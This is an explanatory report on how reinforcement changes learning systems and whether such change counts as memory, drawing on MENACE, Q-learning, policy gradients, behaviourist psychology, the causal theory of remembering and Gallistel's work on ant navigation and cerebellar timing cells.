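# Memory and reinforced state change in learning systems

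## How reward changes a learning system

In reinforcement learning, the training process gives a system's behaviour a numerical score. A fixed rule uses that score to adjust the system, so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely in similar circumstances. The idea is older than computing. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the animal pulled a string or pushed a bar, and timed their escapes over repeated trials. The times fell, in one example from 300 seconds to six or seven. Computer scientists later adopted much of the psychologists' vocabulary, including the word "reinforcement".

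A cat that has learned a trick differs from one that has not, and a trained program likewise differs from an untrained one. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what the difference is. Some hold that training changes only dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Others hold that at least some learning systems also form representations of what happened to them, or of how their surroundings work. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "memory". Much of the disagreement depends on what lasting changes a given learning rule makes, so this section describes the rules first.

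In this report, the agent is whatever learns and acts, and the environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. Reward, in the technical sense, is a number that the training process assigns to behaviour and uses to change the agent. The agent need not enjoy the reward or even receive it. The policy is the rule, held in a table or a network, that turns what the agent perceives into a choice of action, often by giving each action a probability. An episode is one run of interaction from start to end, such as a single game. Reinforcement is a change that makes behaviour followed by reward more likely in similar situations.

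### A learning machine made of matchboxes

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, built a machine out of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. Michie (1963) explains in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* that the machine moves first and has one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions it can meet. Positions that differ only by turning or mirroring the board share a box. Each box holds beads of several colours, one colour for each square where a move could go, and these beads make up the machine's entire policy. To choose a move, the operator shakes the box for the current position and tilts it forward. The colour of the first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determines the square.

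By symmetry, only three opening moves differ: a corner, a side and the centre. The opening box therefore starts with four white, four lilac and four gold beads, and each opening has probability 4/12. In MENACE's first tournament, the operator changed the beads in every box used during a game. After a win, the operator added three beads of the colour picked from that box, and after a draw, one. After a defeat, the operator removed the picked bead. If the machine picks white for its opening move and wins, the opening box then holds seven white beads among fifteen, so the probability of opening with white rises from 4/12 to 7/15, or about 47 per cent. After a draw it would be 5/13, and after a defeat 3/11.

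Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads: three of each colour for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. The same bonus therefore has a larger effect near the end of a game. At the fourth move, with three squares open and one bead for each, a win raises the chosen move's probability from 1/3 to 4/6, while a defeat removes the move from the box permanently. Michie intended later moves to be affected more because he reasoned that more recent choices were probably more responsible for the outcome.

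If the machine instead opens with white in three games and draws all three, the white beads go from four to five, then six, then seven, and the probability again ends at 7/15. Four draws and a defeat give the same result. The box's contents are the same after each of these histories, so inspecting it cannot show which one took place.

The other boxes help narrow down which games were played, because a won game and a drawn game usually pass through different later positions. But whole games can also leave no trace in the machine. The same four moves by MENACE can end in a draw or a defeat, depending on the opponent's last reply. If the draw comes first, each of the four boxes gains a bead and then loses it in the defeat, leaving MENACE exactly as it was before the two games. Michie's computer simulation, which stored odds instead of beads, had the same property. A win multiplied the odds on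 the moves played, and a defeat divided them by the same factor. With a factor of two, a win raises a move's odds from 2:3 to 4:3 (from probability 2/5 to 4/7), and a defeat at the same distance from the end returns them to 2:3.

*A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (Gardner, 1991) contrasts MENACE with Arthur Samuel's draughts-playing program, which analysed its past play and devised new strategies from it. MENACE does neither. Gardner also notes that the boxes used in a game stay open until the game ends. For a few minutes, the open boxes and drawn beads are a record of that game. The operator needs this record to add or remove beads in the right places, and destroys it by closing the boxes.

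### Q-learning

MENACE adjusts its choices directly. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, adjusts estimates of how good each choice is and lets the policy follow from them. The agent keeps a table with one entry, written Q(x, a), for each pairing of a state x with an action a. The entry estimates the total reward to expect from taking a in x and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give the rule for changing an entry after a single step of experience:

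new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × V(y)]

Here r is the reward for the step and y is the next state. V(y) is the largest current entry for any action in y, which is the agent's current estimate of the best return it can get from there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves from its old value towards the new evidence in the brackets. All other entries in the table stay the same.

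Suppose an entry is 2, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. The action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best entry is 4. The bracketed term is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the entry moves halfway from 2 to 4.6, reaching 3.3. A reward of 4.6 followed by a state whose best entry is 0 would also have produced 3.3. Like the bead count, the updated entry reflects the event but does not preserve its details.

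A table of action values can be enough for choosing well. Watkins and Dayan proved that its entries converge on the true optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, each state-action pair has its own entry, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The agent need not build "maps of the domains". A finished table can contain the exact value of turning left at a junction without any information about where left leads. Researchers call this model-free learning. In model-based learning, the agent learns how the world changes and uses that to work out what to do. The successor representation, which stores how often each state tends to follow another, falls between the two.

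The proof relies on a device that is useful for thinking about memory. Each step of experience is written on its own imaginary card, which records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The cards, stacked in order, define an artificial world. To take action a in state x, one searches down from the top of the deck for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin weighted by the learning rate. On heads, one receives the reward and moves to the next state written on the card, then continues with only the cards below it. On tails, one keeps searching down the deck. Watkins and Dayan show that the table entry after n steps is exactly the optimal value of that action in the world made from the first n cards.

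The table is therefore a faithful summary of the deck for one purpose, though the Q-learning agent never has the deck itself. Watkins and Dayan also consider an agent that remembers the details of its experience. It could use each card more than once, and with endless reuse it would arrive at the best actions for the sample of the world it had experienced. An agent with only the table might act identically for a long time, but it could not go back to step forty and use what happened there for a new purpose.

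### Policy gradients

A table needs a separate entry for every situation, which is hopeless for a large neural network that might meet any image or any sentence. The usual course is to adjust the network's weights, the parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of rules for doing so, under the name REINFORCE, and they remain the basic form of what researchers now call policy-gradient learning. The change to a weight w is

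change in w = α × (r − b) × e

where α is again a learning rate and r the reward. The baseline b is a level against which to compare the reward, and may be zero. The last term, e, which Williams calls the characteristic eligibility, is ∂ ln g / ∂w: the derivative, with respect to the weight, of the logarithm of g, where g is the probability of the output that the unit in fact produced, given its input and its weights. Put more plainly, e gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would make the action just taken more probable. When the reward exceeds the baseline the weight moves that way, and when the reward falls short it moves the opposite way.

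The simplest case is a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is the logistic function of its weighted input. Then e is (y − p) × x, where y is the output and x is the input on that connection. If the unit has a single input fixed at 1, p is 0.4, α is 0.5 and there is no baseline, an output of 1 makes e equal to 0.6. A reward of 1 then adds 0.3 to the weight and raises p to about 0.47, while a reward of 3 adds 0.9 and raises p to about 0.62. A reward of −1 lowers p to about 0.33, and a reward of zero changes nothing. Any one of these changes might be a mistake, since a poor action can earn a high reward by luck. Williams proved that the average change never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that it equals α times the gradient of expected reward when all the weights share a learning rate.

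Reward enters this rule as a multiplier on the weight change and does not appear in g, which relates the unit's inputs to its outputs. In Williams's set-up, the network takes in its input and produces an output. The reward then goes out to all the units, and each uses it to alter its weights. Williams uses a separate term, "non-reinforcement input", for the part of the environment's input on which the network bases its behaviour. A policy can thus come to score very well although none of its inputs has ever carried the score. Similarly, no bead or box in MENACE receives the result of a game, and the operator makes all the adjustments. A designer can feed the reward to the policy as a further input, but the rule does not require it. The form of the update does not settle whether a network trained this way has information about what earns reward, because the network may pick that up from its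 other inputs.

Michie's computer program used a forerunner of the baseline. Michie observed that a draw should count as a success for a player who usually loses and as a failure for one who usually wins, so he modified the program to compare each result with a decaying average of earlier ones. Williams describes a running average of reward that serves the same purpose in a network. Past results affect the current update through such an average, but many different sequences of results would produce the same value.

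When reward arrives only at the end of an episode, Williams's rule sums e over all the steps and multiplies the total by the final reward minus the baseline. Every choice in a successful run receives credit, including bad choices that happened not to matter.

### Slow change, fast change and the state of the world

Williams holds the weights constant during an episode, while the units recompute their outputs, called activations, at every step. Weights and activations are both part of the agent's internal state, which is everything inside the agent that can affect its next action. The environment state is the condition of the world outside the agent, such as the position on the board. If a network contains loops, activations from one step feed into the next, so information about an earlier input can persist while the weights stay constant. A language model also has its context, the text it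 can read while it runs, so a name given at the start of a conversation can affect an answer at the end without any change to the weights.

MENACE needs no memory of earlier moves to choose its next one, because a noughts and crosses board already shows everything about them that matters. In many other tasks, what the agent can currently see isn't enough. *Uncovering the 'state'* (Langdon, Song and Niv, 2019) describes one in which a light shows green or red and then goes out, and after a variable delay a lever appears. If the light was green, pressing the lever earns a reward; if it was red, leaving the lever alone does. By the time the lever appears, the two kinds of trial look the same. An agent with a single internal state for "lever present" has to treat them alike, and its rewards will seem more random than they are. An agent that remembers the colour during the delay can get every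 trial right. Training slowly changes weights or table entries to store the general rule, to press after green, whereas the memory of a particular light's colour forms quickly and needs to last only a few seconds.

An agent must discard some details of its past to learn from repetition. Langdon and colleagues point out that no two presentations of a cue are identical, if only because different events came before them. An agent that treated each presentation as a distinct state would never meet the same state twice, so it could never apply what it had learned. Langdon and colleagues formally define a state as a class of equivalent histories, where two histories are equivalent if the agent would respond to whatever comes next with exactly the same actions. By that definition, MENACE is in the same state after a draw and a defeat whose effects cancel out as it was before either game.

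### Three senses of "memory"

In its loosest sense, memory is any lasting effect of experience, including a changed weight, extra beads in a matchbox or a dent in a car door. A narrower sense requires usable information about the past, meaning a state that depends on what happened and that the system can draw on when it acts. The agent that still has the colour of the light when the lever appears has memory in this sense. A still narrower sense is recollection of a particular event, such as a conversation last Tuesday, and not just the facts learned in it. A deck of experience cards would at least supply the material for recollection, whereas a Q-table does not, nor does MENACE once the operator has closed the boxes.

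Nobody in this debate denies that reward has lasting effects, but it is harder to show that those effects give the system information it can use. Seven white beads out of fifteen are evidence that white has done well, and a person who knew the rules could infer this by looking into the box. MENACE uses the beads only by letting one of them roll to the front. One can describe this as a machine acting on information about its past, or as a machine with an altered tendency that an onlooker can interpret. Michie was content with the language of information, and *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982), a later paper in the same series, describes machine learning as involving the "modification or creation by program of stored information structures".

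Some hold that experience only changes a system's dispositions, and they would treat "memory" as an observer's description of a lasting effect. Others reserve the word for systems with a stored representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something, that the rest of the system uses as such, and that can be wrong. A large network might well meet that standard while MENACE's beads do not. On a third view, the answer depends on how one describes the system and where one draws its boundary. The white beads are then just a tendency of the box when it is described alone, but they are also a rough record of results when the description includes the operator, who fills the box and can count the beads.

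## The view that experience changes a system and stores nothing

The escape times of Thorndike's cats fell unevenly, and he saw no moment of insight in them. He concluded that getting out of the box and receiving a piece of fish had stamped in a connection between being in the box and making the movement that opened it. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, an article on the idea's history, describes the process as he understood it as "blind, unconscious, and automatic". He generalised it into the law of effect, under which a response becomes more likely in a situation where it has a satisfying result and less likely where it has an unpleasant one. A cat can learn this way without understanding the latch or recalling any earlier trial.

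B. F. Skinner was the best known of the behaviourists, psychologists who explained behaviour by its circumstances and past consequences without appealing to inner thoughts. He applied the law of effect to memory, arguing that reinforcement changes how people react to what they meet. In a passage from his late essays, reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 2* (2018), he wrote: "It is a changed person, not a memory, that has been 'stored.'" In another passage, which appears in the Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 7* (2020), he accused cognitive scientists of misusing the metaphor of storage. He wrote that the brain is not a library or a museum and that people do not store copies of their experiences "as representations or rules".

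This position appealed to people partly because it often replaced a grand explanation with a simple one. In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Dennett (2010), a critic of Skinner, recounts how Skinner's students watched a pigeon learn to turn in clockwise circles and said that it expected food and hoped for it. Skinner pointed out that they had observed neither expectation nor hope, and that reinforcement of the turns explained everything they had seen. Dennett's other example is the Sphex wasp, which leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she returns it to the threshold and inspects again. One wasp did this forty times, unable to use whatever she kept from one inspection to skip the next.

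### Learning as selection

Skinner classed reinforcement with natural selection as "selection by consequences". *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* quotes him as saying that this kind of causation exists "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". The box opens after only some of the cat's movements, and over time the cat makes more of those movements without picking them out and deciding to keep them. The AI researcher Alex Turner has since made the related point that reward can shape what trained agents do without being what they pursue.

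Behaviour analysts disagree about how literally to take the comparison between evolution and reinforcement. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* contrasts Skinner's view that both are instances of one causal principle with Burgos's objection that the analogy is misleading because natural selection itself acts on the mechanisms of learning. For one simple learning rule, however, the resemblance is exact, and the derivation is short.

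The economist John Cross proposed the rule in the 1970s, building on earlier models by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. The learner has a fixed set of actions and chooses action i with probability pᵢ. If it takes action i and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, then

new pᵢ = pᵢ + u × (1 − pᵢ)

and the probability of every other action shrinks in proportion, to (1 − u) times its old value, so that the total remains 1. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and that A always pays 0.8 and B always pays 0.2. If the learner takes A, the probability of A rises to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it takes B, the probability of B rises to 0.6 and that of A falls to 0.4. Each of these happens half the time, so the probability of A after one trial averages 0.65, an expected rise of 0.15.

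The general case works the same way. With probability pᵢ the learner takes action i, and pᵢ rises by uᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With probability pⱼ it takes some other action j, and pᵢ falls by uⱼpᵢ. Weighting each change by its probability and adding them up gives

expected change in pᵢ = pᵢuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ × (sum of pⱼuⱼ over the other actions) = pᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where ū is the average payoff over all the actions, each weighted by its probability. An action gains probability when it pays better than the learner's current average, and it gains faster the more often the learner already takes it. In the example, 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) is again 0.15.

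Biologists call this the replicator equation, and read pᵢ as the share of a population that belongs to type i and uᵢ as that type's growth rate. If a population has 10,000 dark moths, increasing at a rate of 0.8 a year, and 10,000 pale ones, increasing at 0.2, then after a hundredth of a year it has about 10,080 dark moths and 10,020 pale ones. The dark share has risen from 0.5 to about 0.5015, a rate of 0.15 a year. Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning process itself, not only its average change in a single trial, converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit where the learner's adjustments become ever smaller and more frequent.

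A more general version relates learning to covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Under the "covariance based law of effect" in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, selection changes a behaviour in proportion to its covariance with the reinforcer over repeated episodes. Cross's rule fits this law. If each trial is scored 1 when the learner takes A and 0 when it takes B, the covariance between that score and the payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5, which is again 0.15.

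A population of moths that has become mostly dark shows the effect of many deaths but stores no record of any of them. Cross's learner is similar. It carries only its list of probabilities from one trial to the next. If a trial brings no reward, the list does not change, so a learner that has just tried A without reward is identical to one that did not try it.

The equation describes averages, and an individual learner can differ greatly from them when the adjustments are large. Every payoff in the example is positive, so each choice of B makes B more likely next time, and about one learner in twenty will choose the worse action on every trial forever. The equation also describes only how often the learner takes each action, and an engineer could build a machine that computed exactly the same probabilities from a full record of its trials. The equation therefore proves that a system can improve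 in this way without recollection, but not that a particular animal or program that does so has none.

### Why Dennett thought explanation must end in selection

*Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) argues that any adequate psychology must rest on some version of the law of effect, even though Cross's learner is so simple that human learning might seem to work on an entirely different principle. Psychology has to explain intelligence, and an explanation that relies on an intelligent operator inside the head leaves the operator's intelligence unexplained. Darwin faced a similar demand in biology and met it by explaining apparent design through a process with no designer. The law of effect starts with a stock of more or less arbitrary pairings of stimulus and response, which corresponds to Darwin's varied population. Reinforcers make some pairings recur while others die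 out, without anything in the process having to understand what any pairing is for.

Dennett supports this with an argument about where improvements come from. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information that distinguishes this design from all the alternatives must have a source. If a programmer supplies all of it, the programmer has redesigned the system and the system has not learned. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system was built to change in that way at that time, and the explanation lies in whatever built it. In the remaining case, the old design leaves the outcome open and something arbitrary, from inside or outside the system, helps to settle it. Arbitrary changes are no better than chance, so the system will improve reliably only if it can reject bad ones by criteria it already has. Programmers call this generate-and-test, where one part of a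 program proposes candidates and another accepts or rejects them.

Dennett admits that the argument is sketchy, and it applies widely largely because it uses "arbitrary" broadly. Even a correct map that a stranger hands to a traveller counts as arbitrary, because the traveller's own design did not determine that this map would arrive. Generate-and-test then includes even a student who hears a teacher's statement once and accepts it. The conclusion rules out little about what the learner has at the end.

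Selection can also happen inside an animal. An animal that learns only by acting has to survive its mistakes. Dennett imagines descendants of such animals with an "inner environment", a region of the brain that tests possible actions before the animal carries one out. In a phrase he borrows from Karl Popper, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett lists accurate maps, true beliefs and sound plans among the things that such a process can select. He concludes that behaviourism is not "the road to truth in psychology", although he thinks the behaviourists were right about how an explanation of intelligence must end. His argument concerns how intelligence arises, and it allows the results to include stored representations. Ruling them out requires a separate reason for thinking that the product of selection is not a map.

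### Acting without an inner map

The roboticist Rodney Brooks offered such a reason for a large part of everyday behaviour. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes early mobile robots, among them Shakey at the research institute SRI and the Cart at Stanford, that sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through the model and then moved. They were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available, and they worked in surroundings that their builders had simplified and kept mostly still. Only the angle of the sun changed around the Cart, and the moving shadows threw off its estimate of its position.

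Brooks's own robot, Allen, had no such model and kept checking its sensors. He reports that it did better than the Cart at comparable tasks with much less computation. His slogan was "The world is its own best model." A robot about to pass a wall does not need a stored description of it, since the wall will still be there when the robot looks. Brooks also rejected the assumption that a robot must keep track of individual objects. The game-playing program Pengi uses the label "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now" instead of a label for a particular bee, such as "Bee-27", and its behavior does not depend on whether this is the same bee as two minutes ago.

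Brooks allowed that an observer can legitimately describe a machine like this as having beliefs and goals, even if no data structure in the machine corresponds to them. A Skinnerian can accept everyday talk of memory in the same way. But Brooks's robots were competent because of their design, not because of reward, so they show that capable behaviour doesn't require a full inner model but don't show what training produces. Brooks himself counts the bee label as a representation, defined by the bee's relation to the agent. The slogan also applies only to what the agent can still sense. In the task from Langdon and colleagues, the coloured light has gone out by the time the lever appears, so the agent cannot look again to find out whether it was green.

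### Recall as problem solving

People can say where they were years ago, and an account of learning without storage has to explain how. The behavioural psychologist Dave Palmer attempts a detailed explanation in *A Behavioral Interpretation of Memory* (2017). He separates two things that people call memory, one of which is the lasting control of a stimulus over a response. A pigeon that has earned food for pecking under a red light, and none under a blue light, will peck when the red light comes on again later. Palmer sees no need to add that it remembers anything. He treats simple factual knowledge in a similar way. A neural network that couldn't answer a question about the largest city in Kazakhstan before training outputs "Almaty" afterwards. He says the memory is in the connections, but that they contain no "essence of Almaty".

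Lasting stimulus control cannot explain all recall, as Palmer shows with an example. On Monday someone asks what you ate for breakfast yesterday, and you win a toaster for correctly answering "a bagel and cream cheese". If the prize had simply strengthened that answer to that question, you would repeat it when asked the same question on Tuesday. Instead, you say "scrambled eggs and toast". Palmer concludes that the person must do something between hearing the question and answering it.

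He thinks that something is problem solving, and he compares it to finding the square root of 841. The question slightly strengthens many possible responses, but none enough for the person to say it. The person then produces more prompts by working out that 20 times 20 is 400, which is too small, and 30 times 30 is 900, which is too big. The answer must be in the twenties and close to 30, so now only 28 and 29 are strong. The square of 28 ends in 4 and the square of 29 ends in 1, so the person says 29.

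Palmer recalls the evening of 21 September 2011 the same way. His calendar shows that it was a Wednesday, when he taught behaviour analysis. The syllabus shows a pigeon laboratory, and the class list gives him the students' names. He remembers one student working alone to teach her bird a sequence of actions, but that exercise came later in the semester. In the second week the class would still have been shaping, or rewarding closer and closer approximations to a desired action. He then remembers that one group finished in a single session that night and most did not. Palmer regards any accompanying mental image as behaviour too. He cites Skinner's account, in which being reminded of a person means behaving again as we once did in that person's presence, without an inner copy to look at.

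Palmer also objects directly to the idea of stored memories. He points out that people make confident mistakes. For example, many who read a list of words related to sleep later recall seeing "sleep", which was not on it. This is evidence against a store of perfect copies, but not against representations in general, since a representation can be wrong. He also asks how a store could index yesterday's breakfast, since the label "yesterday" would need updating every midnight. A store indexed by date would avoid this problem, because the person could first work out yesterday's date, much as Palmer does with his calendar.

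The comparison with arithmetic fails in one respect. Anyone who can multiply can find the square root of 841 without having seen the problem before, but Palmer could not work out from a calendar and a class list that one group of students finished early unless that evening had changed him in a way that other evenings had not. He defines a problem as a case where the right response is already "in the repertoire" but is still too weak to be produced. His account explains well how a person reaches such a response, but it hardly explains how a single evening added it to the repertoire. For similar reasons, *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* accepts the behaviourists' emphasis on strategies but keeps internal structures for the strategies to work on.

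### What the change consists of

A critic can accept that experience changes a person and still ask what the change is, since denting a car door and printing a book are both changes. Skinner replied that this was a question for physiology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he excluded inner physiological processes and inner experiences from the proper concerns of psychology. A psychologist could relate past reinforcement to present behaviour and leave the nervous system to physiologists.

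Palmer answers the physiological question by saying that the organism stores "changes in circuitry". He draws on Eric Kandel's research on the sea snail *Aplysia*, in which a threatening stimulus strengthens the connections behind a defensive reflex. Experimenters can also strengthen a connection without threatening the animal, by injecting serotonin around the connection or other substances from the same chemical pathway into the cell. Past events affect what the animal does now only through the state they leave behind, and other causes can produce the same state.

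Dennett uses two chess programs to make a similar point. Each uses its results to adjust the weightings in its evaluation of positions. They play each other all night, and nobody records the games. By morning both have improved. A psychologist who predicts behaviour from a record of reinforcement has no record to use, although the programs' current weightings fully determine how they will play. Dennett predicts their moves by assuming that they will make good ones. He says a Skinnerian could do the same, but would then have to infer that the unrecorded games had reinforced "similar" moves, and the only evidence for this would be that the theory required it.

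Dennett makes the same complaint about explanations of human behaviour. When a man who has never met a robber hands over his wallet under threat, Skinner has to suppose that something relevantly similar happened to him before. Many different histories could have prepared him equally well, and Dennett says that what they share is that he learned the same thing from each, meaning that each stored certain information. A behaviourist could reply that the histories share only the resulting disposition. That is correct for MENACE, where the different runs of games that produce seven white beads have only that count in common. It is less convincing for the man with the wallet, who would presumably also empty his pockets for a woman with a bomb, but keep his money if he saw that the gun was empty. This disposition is hard to specify without mentioning what he believes about the threat. Dennett concedes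 that Skinner would have been right about people if they went on handing over their wallets to robbers with empty guns. Latent learning, in which animals learn the layout of a maze without reward, is a similar problem for behaviourists. Dennett complains that they explained it by positing a curiosity drive without independent evidence for it.

Psychologists can reasonably leave the inner change to physiology, but it is then hard for them to claim that nothing is stored except a changed person, because they have not studied whether the change is a representation. A list of altered synapses would not settle the question either, since a brain that contained a map would presumably store it in synapses too. The question is easy to answer for Cross's learner, because anyone can check that its whole internal state is a short list of probabilities.

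## The view that memory requires a stored representation

Palmer can recall that one group of students finished early on a certain evening only if the evening itself left something in him. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher built a theory of memory on this requirement in their 1966 article "Remembering". A later article about the theory, *Representing the past*, calls it the default view in contemporary philosophy.

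### The causal theory of remembering

Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the three conditions that Martin and Deutscher thought necessary and jointly sufficient for remembering. First, the person now represents the past thing with some accuracy. Describing the thing counts as representing it, and painting it or repeating a sequence of swimming strokes can count too. Second, the person observed the thing at the time or, if it was private, such as an itch, had it themselves. Third, the past experience was operative in producing a state, or a series of states, in the person, which was finally operative in producing the present representation.

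Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, illustrate the third condition with the case of Roger, who goes to a magic show. An accident later erases all memory of his past and makes him invent stories, one of which happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was at the show and now describes it accurately, but he does not remember it, because being there did nothing to produce the story.

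Martin and Deutscher chose the word "operative" because a cause can produce a result even when something else would have produced it anyway. Palmer's syllabus might have been enough to make him say that there was a pigeon laboratory, but he still remembers the laboratory if what the evening left in him actually produced the answer.

They added a clause about prompting. Suppose Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident erases Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him what happened. When Kent repeats the story, the first accident is among the causes of what he says, but he isn't remembering it, because he can repeat only what Gray has just told him. He would be remembering if Gray's story made further details start to come back to him.

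Martin and Deutscher use two cases to argue that a causal chain that stays inside the person's body is neither sufficient nor necessary for memory. In the first, a student burns chemistry formulas from a book into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, yet he remembers only what he wrote on his palm, not what he read in the book. In the second, creatures receive metal boxes at birth and can remember nothing without them. When connected to the boxes, they remember as people do, without consulting them as one might consult a notebook. Martin and Deutscher accept this as memory, so the trace can be anywhere if it plays the right causal role.

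In the last clause, Martin and Deutscher require the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, with at least as many features as there are details that the person can relate. They require this because of cases like this one. Suppose that a hypnotist at the magic show leaves Roger open to suggestion, and that his friend Lane describes the show to him while he is still suggestible. Roger accepts the description. The lasting state that the show left in him helps to produce his account, but it would have helped just as much if Lane had made everything up. The analogue does not have to be a perfect copy. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, explains that people remember an event only to the extent that they retain an analogue of some aspect of it, and otherwise imagine or infer it.

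Roger's suggestibility is the kind of change Skinner had in mind, since Roger's experience has changed how he reacts, but the causal theory doesn't count it as a memory of the show. MENACE fails the theory's test in a similar way, because its beads don't distinguish one win from three draws. Michaelian and Robins drop the structural analogue from the theory because few philosophers now accept it as an account of how mental states represent. They still require each memory to have a distinct state with a distinct content.

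### Carrying information forward in time

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and his co-author Adam King reached a requirement similar to Martin and Deutscher's by asking what a brain needs in order to compute, rather than what it is to remember. *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) summarises the argument of their book, *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), in four steps. First, many abilities, including the navigation of ants and bees, need a memory that the brain can write to and read from. Second, neuroscience and connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, cannot accommodate such a memory. Third, this memory probably consists of molecules such as RNA, not of connections between neurons. Fourth, neuroscientists should therefore adopt a digital, computational theory of cognition. One can accept the first step and reject the others.

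The main evidence for it is dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. Suppose that an ant leaves its nest, walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, and finds food. If the nest is at (0, 0), with the first number for metres east and the second for metres north, then

after the first leg: (0, 0) + (3, 0) = (3, 0)

after the second leg: (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4)

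way home: −(3, 4) = (−3, −4)

length of the way home: √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres

To get home, the ant should run 5 metres in a direction about 37 degrees west of due south. It has never taken this path or been rewarded for taking it. It also cannot work out the path from its latest movement alone, because the way home depends on both the 4 metres north and the 3 metres east that came before.

Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, concludes that something in the animal must carry the sum forward in a form the animal can add to. He also points out that the stored sum must not shrink over time, or the animal's brain would represent it as getting closer to home while it sat still. In the example, a loss of 20 per cent during the meal would turn (3, 4) into (2.4, 3.2). The ant would run in the right direction for 4 metres and stop a metre short of the nest.

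Real ants do this on a much larger scale. *The physical basis of memory* (Gallistel, 2021) describes desert ants foraging on a salt pan in Tunisia, some for more than an hour and over more than 1,200 metres. They count their steps and take their direction from the sun, allowing for its movement through the day. Each step is about a millimetre long, so an ant updates the sum about a million times in a kilometre. When it finds food, it also copies the current sum into another memory, which it can use to return to that spot.

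The sum does not record the ant's route. An ant that walked 4 metres north and then 3 metres east would also hold (3, 4), as would one that wandered for a kilometre and ended at the same spot. The sum resembles an entry in a Q-table in this respect, but the ant can do different things with it. Gallistel defines a symbol as something that carries information about something else and enters into operations suited to that information. The ant can operate on its sum in this way by adding a step, reversing the sum to get home, or keeping a copy for a later trip.

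The ant's running sum of its movements explains how its disposition to run in a particular direction changes with every step. A behaviourist could correctly say that the ant at the food is disposed to run 5 metres to the south-west, but this doesn't explain the change. If the ant relied on a separate trained response for each place, it would need more than 31,000 of them to cover every square metre within 100 metres of the nest, and reward would have to establish each one. Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes raised the same difficulty. An association between the nest and the food would not help either. Gallistel argues that an association is not a fact, because nothing follows from it. Someone who knows only that A is associated with B cannot tell whether A is near B or was once married to B.

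Gallistel's case for molecules is weaker. A chain of RNA can store two bits in each unit, and cells add between 10 and 100 units a second. Gallistel estimates that storing an ant's position this way for an hour would use fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, while a single nerve impulse uses about 100 million. He adds that the ant needs about two million distinguishable symbols in that hour, too many to build from cells or synapses, the junctions between neurons. But a running sum can be overwritten, so it doesn't need a separate part for each value, just as a car's odometer can show a million readings with only a few wheels. Molecular storage would take little energy by these estimates, but that doesn't establish that the brain uses it. How the ant physically holds its sum is still unknown.

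### An interval learned by a single cell

Experiments on blinking give more direct evidence about location. If a tone regularly comes a fixed fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to respond to the tone by blinking at about the moment the puff is due. It must therefore retain the length of the interval. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues reported that single Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellar cortex, can learn this interval. These cells normally fire steadily, which inhibits the next cells in the pathway. After training, a Purkinje cell pauses its firing in response to the tone, and the pause triggers the blink.

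Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, analysed many such recordings trial by trial. (An engram is a memory trace.) The recordings come from ferrets whose forebrains the experimenters had disconnected. Electrical pulses replaced the tone and the puff, and the training intervals ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 seconds. In one experiment, the experimenters recorded from ten cells that normally fired about 40 to 80 times a second, and gave a pair of stimuli every 15 seconds for up to four hours. For seven of the cells, the first stimulus lasted 0.3 seconds and the second followed 0.02 seconds later. For the other three, the second stimulus came 0.2 seconds after the first began, and the first continued past it, so the end of the first could not serve as the cue. In one cell, the pause was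 clear after 250 trials.

When the trained interval was longer, the pauses began and ended proportionally later. A single volley of input was enough to trigger a pause, and further volleys made no difference, so the cell was not simply following the timing of its input during the test.

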